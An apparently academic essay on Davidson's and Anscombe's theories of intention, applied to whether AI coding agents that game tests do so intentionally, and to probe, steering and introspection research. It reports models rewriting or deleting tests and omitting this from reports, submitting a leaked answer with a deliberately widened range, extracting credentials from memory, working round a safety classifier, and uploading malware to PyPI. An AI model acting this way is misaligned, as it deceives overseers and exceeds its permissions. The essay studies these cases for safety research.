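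On Davidson's account, something a person does is their action if it is intentional under at least one description. An officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, has sunk the *Bismarck*, although he didn't mean to. We can also extend the description of an act to include its consequences, which Davidson, following Joel Feinberg, calls the accordion effect. The coding agent's edit was intentional under some description and hid a bug, so the agent hid the bug even if it misread the task, but this doesn't establish that it meant to hide it.

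Philosophers still disagree about whether such cases involve only one act. *By* argues that someone who signals by whistling does one thing that has two descriptions. Hornsby agrees that flipping a switch and turning on a light can be one action, but prefers to call them two things that the person did. The experiments below don't depend on who is right, because both sides accept that a person can intend to flip the switch without intending to turn on the light.

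### Three descriptions of the edit

"Editing a file", "making the suite pass" and "cheating" may all be true of what the coding agent did, but Davidson lists cheating, with lying and asserting, among the verbs that describe only intentional actions. In this sense, an agent can't cheat by accident. AISI uses the word more loosely, for any step outside the rules. Researchers who sort transcripts into "cheating" and "not cheating" in Davidson's sense have already answered the question they meant to investigate. They need a description that is true whatever the agent intended, such as "making broken code look sound".

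Misreading is the opposite case. Davidson points out that nobody can misread a sign intentionally, but a misreading is still a reading and therefore an action. If an agent updated a test because it misread its task and thought the test was out of date, it updated the test intentionally.

The "Why?" questions separate our three explanations of the edit, assuming that the agent answers truthfully.

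| | Why did you retype that line? | Why did you change the price? | Why did you make broken code look sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cheated | To change the price | To make the suite pass | So that the programmer would accept the work |
| It misread the task | To change the price | To bring the test up to date | It was not aware of doing so |
| It blundered | To tidy the layout | It was not aware of doing so | It was not aware of doing so |

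To check these answers inside a network, researchers have to ask which description played a part in producing the edit. This goes beyond Anscombe, who held that the series sets out an order among descriptions and does not report a process in the agent's mind. She also argued that no extra feature, present at the time, makes an action intentional. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) reconstructs her argument. The extra feature would have to determine the description under which the act is intentional. But an inner feature is connected only by luck with the descriptions that are true of what the person does, so it can't make the act intentional under any of them.

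Millgram makes the same point with a joke about making a salad. If an intention could be attached to an activity from outside, someone could chop vegetables intentionally as part of their commute. Millgram thinks this doesn't persuade philosophers such as Bratman because, on their view, an intention directs the activity and so has to fit it. That seems a good reply for a state that directs what a network does. But the argument still applies to a feature that is merely active during the act, because such a feature could be just a label.

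The order of the descriptions should produce an asymmetry. If the agent changed the price in order to make the suite pass, removing the aim of passing should stop it from changing the price, but blocking the price change should not remove the aim. If the agent knew a description was true but did not act because of it, removing that description should not affect the edit.

### Why an active "cheating" feature is not enough

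A feature for cheating can be active without any intent to cheat. When Anthropic used features to search the training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, it had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about a feature's concept or writing fiction about it.

A feature can also be active because the model recognises what it is doing, even if it doesn't think the act is wrong. In one session described in Anthropic's system card (the report that accompanies a model), a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed with the classifier, left the flag out, and wrote a comment telling the user to add it when launching the script. Features for evasion, secrecy and violating a policy were active as the model wrote the comment, which mentioned none of these things.

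The researchers also used an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. Its output suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate and thought it right to leave the decision to the user. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. So although this looks like deliberate evasion, the model may have intentionally avoided a block without intentionally doing anything it took to be forbidden.

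A "cheating" feature isn't necessary for intentional cheating either. People who cheat on their taxes may never think of it as cheating, and an agent could set out to make the programmer believe that broken code works without representing this as against any rule. Whether the agent cheated intentionally depends on whether it represented the facts that make its act cheating, and whether those representations helped to produce the act.

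### Descriptions that fit the same cases

Probes have a more basic problem. Suppose researchers collect runs in which an agent either rewrote the failing test or repaired the function, and train a probe to detect the agent making broken code look sound. In these runs, the agent made broken code look sound exactly when it edited a test. The two descriptions are therefore coextensive (they fit the same cases) and give every run the same label. A probe learns only from the activations and the labels, so training produces the same probe for both descriptions. The researchers may believe they have a probe for deception when they have one for edited test files, and collecting more runs of the same two kinds won't help.

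They need contrast cases, in which one description is true and the other is false. Three descriptions can be true or false in eight combinations, and the coding example can supply all of them.

| Case | What the agent does | Edits a test | Makes the suite pass | Makes broken code look sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes the function's wrong price into the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Updates the test after the programmer changes the rounding rule | Yes | Yes | No |
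| 3 | Makes the function return the right price for the tested input only | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Repairs the function | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Deletes the check that exposes the bug, while another test still fails | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Adds a failing test that exposes the bug | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | Reports that the function works, although its test fails | No | No | Yes |
| 8 | Reports that the test fails | No | No | No |

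The original runs contained only cases 1 and 4. Cases 2 and 3 show what the probe has learned. A probe that detects edited tests will wrongly flag case 2 and miss case 3, while one that detects broken code being made to look sound will get both right. Any two of the descriptions agree on four of the eight cases, so a probe that has learned the wrong description will score 50%, which is chance.

Cases 1 and 2 make the most useful pair, because the agent can type the same characters in both. They differ in what the programmer said beforehand, so the probe might detect only a message about rounding. Researchers should therefore include versions of case 1 in which the programmer changes the rule for another product, and versions of case 2 in which the agent finds the new rule in a price list.

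Even this design does not separate some descriptions. In every case where the agent makes broken code look sound, it also does something the programmer would object to. To separate these, we could add a case where the programmer asks for a deliberately misleading demonstration to use in a training course, or one where the agent deletes a test against instructions and openly admits it. No finite set of cases will rule out every alternative description, but the cases only need to separate the descriptions that the accusation depends on.

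Even a successful probe shows only that information can be decoded. The next step is to remove the probe's direction from the activations just before the edit, in new runs of case 1, and compare the effect with that of removing the direction for a passing suite or random directions. If the edit stops only when the direction for a passing suite is removed, the agent was making the suite pass and did not deceive anyone on purpose.

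Researchers can also separate the descriptions by changing the situation, for example by letting the agent discover that the programmer reads every changed test but never changes one back. Rewriting the test would then still make the suite pass, but it would no longer make the code look sound. If the agent's goal is only to make the suite pass, it has no reason to change its method, but if its goal is to make the code look sound, it should switch to changing something the programmer is less likely to read, such as case 3.

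### What researchers have read during disputed acts

Investigators of real incidents also have to work out under which description an act was intentional. In August 2026, the evaluator METR had to ask whether OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems were stealing answers or finding out how they would be scored.

Anthropic's system card describes an episode very close to our example. Claude Mythos Preview was instructed to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test. It reasoned that "removing a file is different" from modifying one and that this file was a redundant old version. It then reported that the five tests passed and did not mention the deletion.

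The model had found a description under which it was obeying its instructions. But when the researchers read its activations, they found that a feature for knowingly breaking rules was active as it deleted the file. The verbaliser's output included worry about a penalty for deleting tests, and it referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, although the model never wrote about grading. No feature for grading appeared, which Anthropic attributes to the limits of its features. These readings would make it hard to believe the model if it claimed not to know that it was breaking a rule. But they don't show that this knowledge, or the thought of a grader, helped cause the deletion. The researchers altered nothing in this episode, and they note that they did not test the causal effect of the model's awareness of a grader.

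In another episode, the description under which the model was acting seems to have changed partway through. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing something else, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which supports the view that it was not intentionally looking up the answer. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active, and the model submitted the leaked number.

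The change in the features is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text now included a leaked answer, and a feature for privileged information might respond to that whatever the model did next. The model's margin of error is stronger evidence. The model had the exact figure but deliberately gave a wider range, and wrote that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Widening the range makes good sense as a way to avoid suspicion, but little sense as an attempt to give the best estimate.

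Anthropic did intervene in a third case. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from a running program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active on and off throughout. The researchers steered this feature in both directions and generated new continuations.

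| What they altered | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Weakened the feature | Searched for credentials less, and worked on the task by ordinary means |
| Strengthened the feature | Searched for credentials less, and often refused the task as unsafe |

The feature therefore affected the act, but this does not show that the model searched the memory because doing so was unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky method and a negative attitude towards it, so that weakening it removes the idea of the method and strengthening it makes the model reject the method. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more common, before stronger settings led mainly to refusals. "Searching a program's memory" and "doing something unsafe" seem to share a direction here, so the problem of coextensive descriptions recurs within a single feature. An investigator who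 only weakened the feature would have seen misconduct fall and might have reported that the model meant to do something unsafe.

These sessions involved early versions of the model, and Anthropic presents them as examples and case studies. They show what such readings can look like, but we can't use them to estimate how often an active feature for cheating accompanies an intention to cheat.

### Asking the agent why

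The simplest way to find the order of an agent's reasons is to ask it Anscombe's question. This usually works with people, but Speaks raises the case of self-deception, in which someone acts intentionally and is wrong about why. Speaks sees no way for Anscombe's account to deal with this case.

Anthropic learned to be cautious about such answers after Claude models attacked real companies during hacking exercises in 2026. The exercises were supposed to be simulations, but a setup mistake left the models connected to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that everything around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted this as the explanation, but it later withdrew that claim, writing that it should not have relied solely on the model's stated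 beliefs.

The dispute is over whether the model was solving an exercise or attacking strangers. The researchers went back to the point just before the model committed to the upload, added evidence that the internet was real, and let it continue. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%, so the model changed its description of the act without becoming less likely to carry it out. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. Its belief about the target therefore affected what it did, but much less than its written reasoning implied.

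The evidence better supported the explanation given by another model, Claude Opus 4.7. It recognised that it was attacking a real company but took the company to be part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The description "attacking an authorised target" therefore apparently helped to produce its behaviour.

Answers to direct questions were even less reliable. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note. When it admitted possible harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited what it was doing only 7% of the time. At least some of these answers must be wrong about what it believed.

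It also matters whether the model writes its reason before or after it acts. A reason written beforehand becomes part of the text the model continues from, so it can help to cause the act even if it began as an excuse. The researchers tested this with an unreleased Claude model that had broken into other companies' systems. The model backed off in every run when they started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, in no runs when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated, and in 14% of runs when the opening was neutral. A reason given afterwards can't have caused the act, so it is useful only if it draws on what did cause it.

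Anthropic nevertheless trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Their experience is a fair reason to be careful with the newer tools, but it doesn't make the answers true. It is better to treat each answer as a prediction. If the coding agent says it changed the price to make the suite pass, it should leave the price alone in a run where the suite already passes.

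Researchers could also check the series itself by making several copies of the run and starting each at a different description, asking one copy why it retyped the line and another why it wanted the suite to pass. If the answers report a real order, they should fit into the same series. Researchers should also ask some copies about something the agent did not do, or could not have known it was doing, such as why it slowed down a colleague's program. If the agent refuses those questions and answers the others, its answers are some evidence about its reasons, but if it supplies a reason for everything, its stated reason for the edit is very weak evidence.

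## Knowing what one is doing without observing it

An agent that explains its act afterwards may be guessing from the transcript, as an investigator would. Anscombe thought that people who act intentionally don't have to do this. Someone ringing a bell on purpose can say so without checking.

Anscombe classed knowing what one is doing as "knowledge without observation", which she introduced with the example of posture. People can usually say whether a knee is bent without looking at it or going by a tingle in it. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, traces the example to Wittgenstein's late writings. Teichman explains that Anscombe counts this as knowledge because people can be wrong about their posture, so knowing it differs from merely thinking one knows it. Anscombe did not think that being able to say where one feels pain was knowledge in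 this sense.

People's knowledge of their own intentional actions is also practical knowledge, which Anscombe, borrowing from Thomas Aquinas, described as "the cause of what it understands". Knowing that a knee is bent, by contrast, doesn't bend it. Anscombe imagined a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders. He can't see the site and gets no reports from it. If all goes well, he knows what is being built there because it is being built on his orders. An inspector could learn the same facts by visiting, but the inspector's knowledge would have no part in producing the building.

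Schwenkler thinks in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* that this causal claim matters more to Anscombe's book than the claim about observation. On one reading, the knowledge is a formal cause, which makes a set of movements the action that it is. The man at the pump moves his arm, pumps water and poisons the household, and these form one action because he understands each as a means to the next. Schwenkler adds that this understanding must guide what happens. If the shopper in Anscombe's example wants butter and notices that he has picked up margarine, he puts it back and looks for butter, whereas a man who picked something up just to see what it was would only correct his opinion.

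Schwenkler argues that practical knowledge can rest partly on perception. He thinks Anscombe modelled human knowledge too closely on God's, because people, unlike God, constantly need feedback to stay on course. This amendment helps in applying her account to a coding agent, which reads files and error messages at almost every step.

Practical knowledge also has to be true. Anscombe describes someone who says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. The mistake is in the performance, as with the margarine, but the person still doesn't know they are pressing Button A, because they aren't. Özaltun quotes the philosopher John McDowell as insisting that "the saying needs to be true in the ordinary way".

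### The carbon copier

Anscombe seems committed to the thesis that, necessarily, an agent is doing something intentionally only if it knows that it is doing it (Kirley 2022, *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*). The best-known counterexample is Davidson's man with the carbon paper. As he presses hard on the page, he neither knows nor confidently believes that he is making ten legible copies, but Davidson is certain that if he is, he is doing so intentionally.

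One reply, which Shepherd and Carter (2022) attribute to several philosophers, is that he isn't intentionally producing the ten copies. Perhaps he is only intentionally pressing hard, or trying to make ten. This seems hard to accept, because the ten copies are what he was working for and result from his own effort.

Another reply is that an action can be under way without ever being completed, so the man might know that he is making ten copies without knowing whether he will succeed. This would also answer an objection that Kneer, in *Success and Knowledge in action*, considers even stronger than Davidson's. The objection is that while the man is still writing, there is no fact yet about whether he will succeed, so he can't know that he will. But the reply doesn't work in every case. Anscombe says that if the pipe from the pump has a hole in it, the man at the pump is not replenishing the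 house's water supply, whatever he thinks he is doing. Likewise, if no ink is reaching the tenth sheet, the copier may not be making ten copies.

Schwenkler drops the requirement that someone acting intentionally know what he is doing. Suppose there are two identical pumps, only one of which leads to the house, and the man happens to have noticed only that one. He fills the cistern intentionally, but he is right by luck, so he doesn't know that he is filling it. On Schwenkler's view, he must only think of himself as filling it and be disposed to change what he does if he finds out that he isn't. Even this may be too strong, because the copier isn't confident that he is making ten copies. But he would still press harder if he saw that the tenth sheet was blank, and that disposition seems to be the part of the condition worth keeping.

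A coding agent that can't run the tests is in the copier's position. It may change the expected price hoping, but not knowing, that the tests will pass. If they do pass, its uncertainty doesn't excuse the change. Evidence that an agent knew what it was doing would therefore support a charge of cheating, but the charge could still be true even if the agent didn't know.

### A word the model did not choose

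In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes the experiment that comes closest to Anscombe's question. He tested whether a model can distinguish a word it meant to say from one that someone else inserted into its response.

The model reads a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and has to say immediately what word it thinks of. Before it answers, Lindsey inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", as if the model had said it, a technique called prefilling. Lindsey then asks the model whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models usually say it was an accident.

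A model could reach this verdict by rereading the sentence and working out afresh what it would have said, or by using the activations in which it had been preparing its answer. To find out which, Lindsey repeated the experiment but added a direction for "bread" to the activations on the sentence, which comes before the forced word. The direction was calculated by recording the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. Adding it made the model more likely to say that it had meant "bread". In the published examples, the model also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

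Lindsey did this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in Opus 4.1 it peaked at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. As a control, Lindsey added the same direction to the question that follows the forced word, which had no similar effect. If the direction just pushed the model towards "bread", or towards answering yes, it would probably have worked there too, so it apparently matters that the concept was present before the word.

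This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on its earlier activations, but weaker evidence that those activations held an intention. The injection may have made the sentence itself seem related to bread, in which case the model could reasonably accept "bread" as its answer on rereading. Lindsey also had the model copy out the sentence to check that the injection hadn't overwritten the text, but a model could copy the words correctly and still associate them with bread. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between the raw text and a finished intention.

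### Changing the record after the answer

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, changed the record even later. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, then asked whether somebody had prefilled the start of its answer. After its ordinary dialogue training, the model tends to settle on a topic before it writes, and gives much the same one each time.

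Once the answer was complete, the researchers replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those for a different request, such as "Describe haggis", and left the answer unchanged. A model that had chosen its own food now reported a prefill. These false reports occurred in all eight subjects tested, though not at every point where the researchers made the change. The model normally detected a prefilled answer about haggis, but it stopped doing so when the researchers swapped in the activations for the haggis request. Across five subjects, its probability of reporting a prefill fell from 56–99% to below 1%, except in one subject, where it fell to 16%.

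The change worked when made just before the verdict, so the model must make the comparison when asked, not while writing. But the stored activations contain both the user's request and any intention the model had formed. After the swap, it is as if the user had asked for haggis and received an answer about some other food. Anyone reading that exchange would suspect something was wrong, without knowing what the model had intended. A better test would change the chosen food but not the request.

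Models also rely on clues that any reader could use. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's stable preferences, such as its preference for indie games over blockbusters. When asked whether any text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on its position, and never disowned unaltered text. Models disowned text mainly because its style was unfamiliar.

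The results on coding tasks are more worrying for an investigator. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 denied that most of its own successful work was its own. In some transcripts, hidden formatting tags had revealed the insertion, and removing them changed the results substantially. If our coding agent says it never meant to change the price, it may say so because the change turned out badly.

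### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey's best-known result comes from a separate task with no forced word. Lindsey tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its activations, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before naming the concept. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and the standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network, where injections did not affect whether the model disowned a forced word. The model therefore probably uses different mechanisms for the two tasks.

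Other researchers have since found the ability in open models. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the concept only through stored activations. Its probability of reporting an injection was 0.3% when there had been one and 0.2% when there hadn't. After it read a document explaining how such detection might work, these rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The logit lens showed a strong leaning towards "yes" in the middle and later layers, which mostly disappeared in the last two or three layers.

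A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about its earlier states. But accuracy depended strangely on the wording of the prompt. The best of 24 prompts, with 84% accuracy, combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient with meaningless filler text. The explanatory document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced part of the mechanism by which Google's Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. Some features promote the answer "no" by default. Injecting a concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress them, which lets the model answer "yes". Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on a shared set of later ones. When the researchers removed a direction involved in refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8%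 to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. They think that training models to deny having thoughts also teaches them to deny detecting injected ones. The ability emerged during preference training, and imitating good answers alone did not produce it.

A model's ability to detect an injected concept is largely separate from its ability to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. When the injection stopped before the reply began, the model still reported it about as often, but it named the concept correctly much less often if the injection was at later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect an anomaly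 and then guess its content, and that continued injection helps them guess correctly.

They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may sense that something has affected them and then make up an explanation. By contrast, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model picked some concepts correctly from a list of nine, including "programming" in 99.9% of trials, though it never picked "bread" or "cats". Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a concept more likely to come up without the model recognising it as something in its own activations. If so, picking the right word shows that the injection still has an effect, but not that the model knows about it.

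### Whether this is introspection at all

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that can't be worked out from the input, and the model must form a representation *about* one of its own representations. An alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would meet the first condition but not the second.

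Researchers re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models. When the researchers used shuffling to break the link between the labels and the text's meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. The models may therefore have only been classifying the input sentences.

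For injected concepts, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had detected real injections above chance, but they often reported an injection in these trials too. That answer might be reasonable if the only alternative is "nothing happened", so the researchers let the models choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither. Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly chose "neither". This is a serious failure, because the manipulation was visible in the prompt. It suggests that these models detect that something is unusual but not that somebody has altered their activations.

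This explanation doesn't fit the forced-word experiment as well. Adding "bread" to a sentence about a clock should make the model's state more unusual, so a general alarm should make the model more likely to call the word an accident, but it became less likely. The model seems to compare the word with what came before it, which is more specific than noticing an anomaly. Singh and colleagues' second condition still applies, since a network could make that comparison without representing anything as its own intention. Lindsey also lists such a representation among the criteria for introspection and acknowledges that the experiments don't demonstrate it directly.

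### A forged shopping list

Suppose someone slips margarine into the shopper's basket, secretly changes "butter" to "margarine" on his list, and asks whether he meant to buy the margarine. He checks the list and says yes. Although the list is his own, here he is using it as the detective would, as evidence of what he was doing. The model in Lindsey's experiment is in a similar position. It claims to have intended a word that a researcher wrote, and it bases that claim on a record the researcher forged. The model's knowledge didn't produce the word, and its claim is false, so the claim can't express practical knowledge.

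The experiment doesn't show that models lack practical knowledge, though, because it was about the past, and Anscombe's claim is about what people are doing now. People also rely on memory when they say what they meant to do yesterday, and someone could mislead them too.

Using earlier activations also need not count as observation. Everything a network computes depends on earlier activations, just as a person's knowledge of their posture depends on nerves. For Anscombe, a person knows something by observation when they have a separately describable sensation that serves as their criterion for saying it. It is doubtful that a network has anything corresponding to such a sensation. A better question, drawn from Schwenkler's version, is whether the information guides the act or only describes it.

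Detecting an injected concept has even less to do with practical knowledge, because the concept isn't something the model is doing, and nobody suggests that the model brings it about by knowing of it. A model that detected the concept every time would have something more like a person's knowledge that their own knee is bent.

### Testing for knowledge that produces the act

A test of practical knowledge should take place while the agent is still acting. Researchers could pause the coding agent after it opens the test file, make two copies of the run, ask one what it is doing and let the other continue. They would then change the state thought to represent what the agent is doing, and again question one copy and let the other continue. The table compares an agent whose knowledge guides its act with one that only keeps track of what it does.

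| What the researchers do | Knowledge that guides the act | Knowledge that only describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the state before the edit | The answer and the edit both change, and still agree | The answer changes but the edit doesn't |
| Force a wrong step and leave the state alone | The agent corrects the step | The agent changes its description |
| Hide the text of the latest step from the agent | It can still say what it is doing | It has to guess |

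For the first row, they could patch in the state from a run in which the programmer had changed the rounding rule. The agent should then say that it is bringing the test up to date, and the other copy should do that, for instance by correcting the other prices the new rule affects. They should also show the transcript to a different model and ask it what the agent is doing. If that model answers equally well, the agent's answer may not depend on special access to its own states.

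The second row corresponds to pressing the wrong button. Researchers could make the agent type 4.34 on the line below the one it was about to edit. If it meant to change the rounding test, it should undo the edit and redo it on the right line. If it accepts the new line and finds a reason for it, it is treating its own behaviour as the detective treats the shopper's. An agent that was only tidying the layout should restore the original price, which would help distinguish an accident from the other two explanations.

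Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of correction. When they inserted reasoning that favoured the option Claude Opus 4.5 normally rejects, the model moved away from that option in 48.6% of cases. In about a quarter of all cases, it did so while still saying, when asked, that the text was its own. So models can correct reasoning that they can't identify as inserted. But the model could have worked out its preference again from the question, so this doesn't show that an earlier intention was guiding it.

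The answer and the act could also agree because they have a common cause. If 4.34 is strongly active, the agent may both write it and mention it when asked, even though neither depends on the agent understanding what it is doing. Researchers therefore need to ask about more than the next token, such as what the edit is for, and check that changing the state that produces the answer also changes later steps. If the agent says it is making the suite pass, changing that state should also affect what it does when it finds the file locked.

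Even a clear success would support Schwenkler's reading more than Anscombe's own words. It would show that a representation of the act helps cause the act, while on the formal reading the agent's understanding is part of what makes it the act it is. Researchers also shouldn't require the agent to be confident. An agent that can't run the tests may answer "I'm trying to get the suite to pass, but I don't know whether this will work". If it then corrects a misplaced edit, it has as much control over what it is doing as the man with the carbon paper.

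## Whether evidence from inside a network can identify an intention

The tests proposed for belief, planning, commitment and practical knowledge all rely on the same kind of inference. Researchers list the roles that a mental state plays in people, look for an internal state of the network that plays them, and conclude that the network has that mental state. Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards are such a list for belief, and Williams's five features are one for intention. Friedman and Duede call this approach the Common-Sense Methodology and, as they state it, the internal state must fit exactly one list. A direction that mixes preference with confidence, like the one that rose when researchers trained models to pick a particular word, might fit two lists, in which case the method couldn't classify it.

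Some critics object to the experiments, and others object to inferring an intention from evidence inside a network. A few deny that intentions are located inside anything, or that a language model could have them.

### Believing something and accepting it

As in their reply about Plan B, Friedman and Duede argue that researchers have to observe a system in many situations to tell similar mental states apart. Their example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which Bratman described in 1992. To accept something is to treat it as true for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A defence lawyer preparing a case may accept that the client is innocent but privately doubt it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while what people accept varies with the stakes.

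A truth probe can't easily distinguish belief from acceptance, because an accepted claim also guides what a system does, turns up in many subjects and has to fit with other claims. The difference matters for the coding agent, which made an honest mistake if it believed the test was out of date, but has a much weaker excuse if it only accepted this because that let it finish the task.

Researchers could raise the stakes without adding any evidence, for instance by mentioning that the function will issue real invoices. If the agent believes that the test is out of date, it should go on believing this, but if it only accepts it, it may stop. However, the agent might check the rounding rule in either case, just as someone who firmly believes they locked the door may still check it before a long trip. Researchers would learn more by also measuring whether the internal state weakens when the stakes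 rise. The best reply to Friedman and Duede is therefore to vary the situation and examine the network's internal state each time.

They would probably agree with some of this, since they think work on internal mechanisms is worth pursuing once behaviour has shown what to look for. They cite research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through an electric field. Biologists had been applying signals to the whole fish, and learned only by watching the fish catch prey that such broad signals were mainly communication and that prey produced narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that behaviour suggests which mechanisms to look for and helps to rule some out, so the contrast between research on behaviour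 and research on mechanisms is misleading.

Friedman and Duede go further and suggest largely setting aside the question of whether models have mental states. They describe a study in which researchers asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then let them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated such questions or read about them, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can describe this result without mentioning belief. That description may be enough for deciding how to deploy a model, but not for deciding whether a false report was a lie or a mistake. The study also doesn't show whether the models had come to believe the new view or only to accept it.

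### Rules outside the head and labels outside the network

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains a "Chomsky module", which holds the rules of grammar. The speaker normally talks by using shortcuts instead, such as remembering an old sentence and swapping some of the words, and the module occasionally checks and corrects these shortcuts. Cappelen and Dever think that this speaker is following the rules, although a scan during speech would show only the shortcuts. The module needn't even be in the speaker's head, because a consulting linguist could do the checking and correcting instead.

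Training could have the same role for the coding agent as the module. If training kept correcting the agent's shortcuts until they served a certain goal, we might say the agent pursues this goal even though nothing represents it when the agent acts. That seems reasonable for a general tendency, but it is less convincing for a single edit. If the agent meant to deceive the programmer in one run and misread the task in another, its training can't explain the difference, because the training was the same for both.

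Cappelen and Dever argue that internal findings aren't sufficient, using the example of a network that identifies animals in pictures. Researchers calculate which image activates one of its neurons most strongly, see something like a dog's snout, and conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But "snout" is the researchers' description of a pattern of pixels, and the network may not represent snouts. Cappelen and Dever compare this to discovering that neurons in the shape of Argentina light up whenever someone thinks about Aristotle, which wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina.

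This is a fair criticism of anyone who labels a feature by looking at it. It is less damaging to experiments that fix the label beforehand, include cases where rival labels give different predictions, and then change the activations. But as Millière and Buckner explain, even these experiments leave out the state's proper function, which we need to know before we can call one of its responses a mistake. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and sometimes to bees. We would like to say that the frog mistakes bees for flies, but the causes alone fit equally well with a state that represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong.

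Cappelen and Dever allow that internal findings could support conclusions about thought when combined with further philosophical argument. A theory of intention is meant to provide part of that argument. But Cappelen and Dever prefer to start from what anyone can observe. In their view, when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it, and answering a question involves beliefs and intentions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, object that sustained, sensible dialogue may only make the illusion of a mind more convincing, as the chatbot ELIZA did in a small way in the 1960s.

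Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, their argument doesn't help much with the disputed edit. An agent acts intentionally whether it cheats, misreads its task or blunders while tidying a file, so we can't identify the intention behind the edit just by observing that the agent has intentions.

### Intentions as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists deny that a belief or intention has to match any particular internal state. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals. Freire and colleagues report that he thought this the most effective way to predict and explain some systems. Davidson also contributed to this tradition, although he held that reasons are causes. In his work on "radical interpretation", he asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from their behaviour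 alone. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the philosopher David Chalmers draws on this idea to propose that researchers compile logs of an AI system's attitudes.

As Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman state the view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the part about beliefs into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, judging who is the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions, some requesting a probability and others a decision.

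They then tried to explain all 16 answers by a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief. For decisions with stated costs or payoffs, they used this formula:

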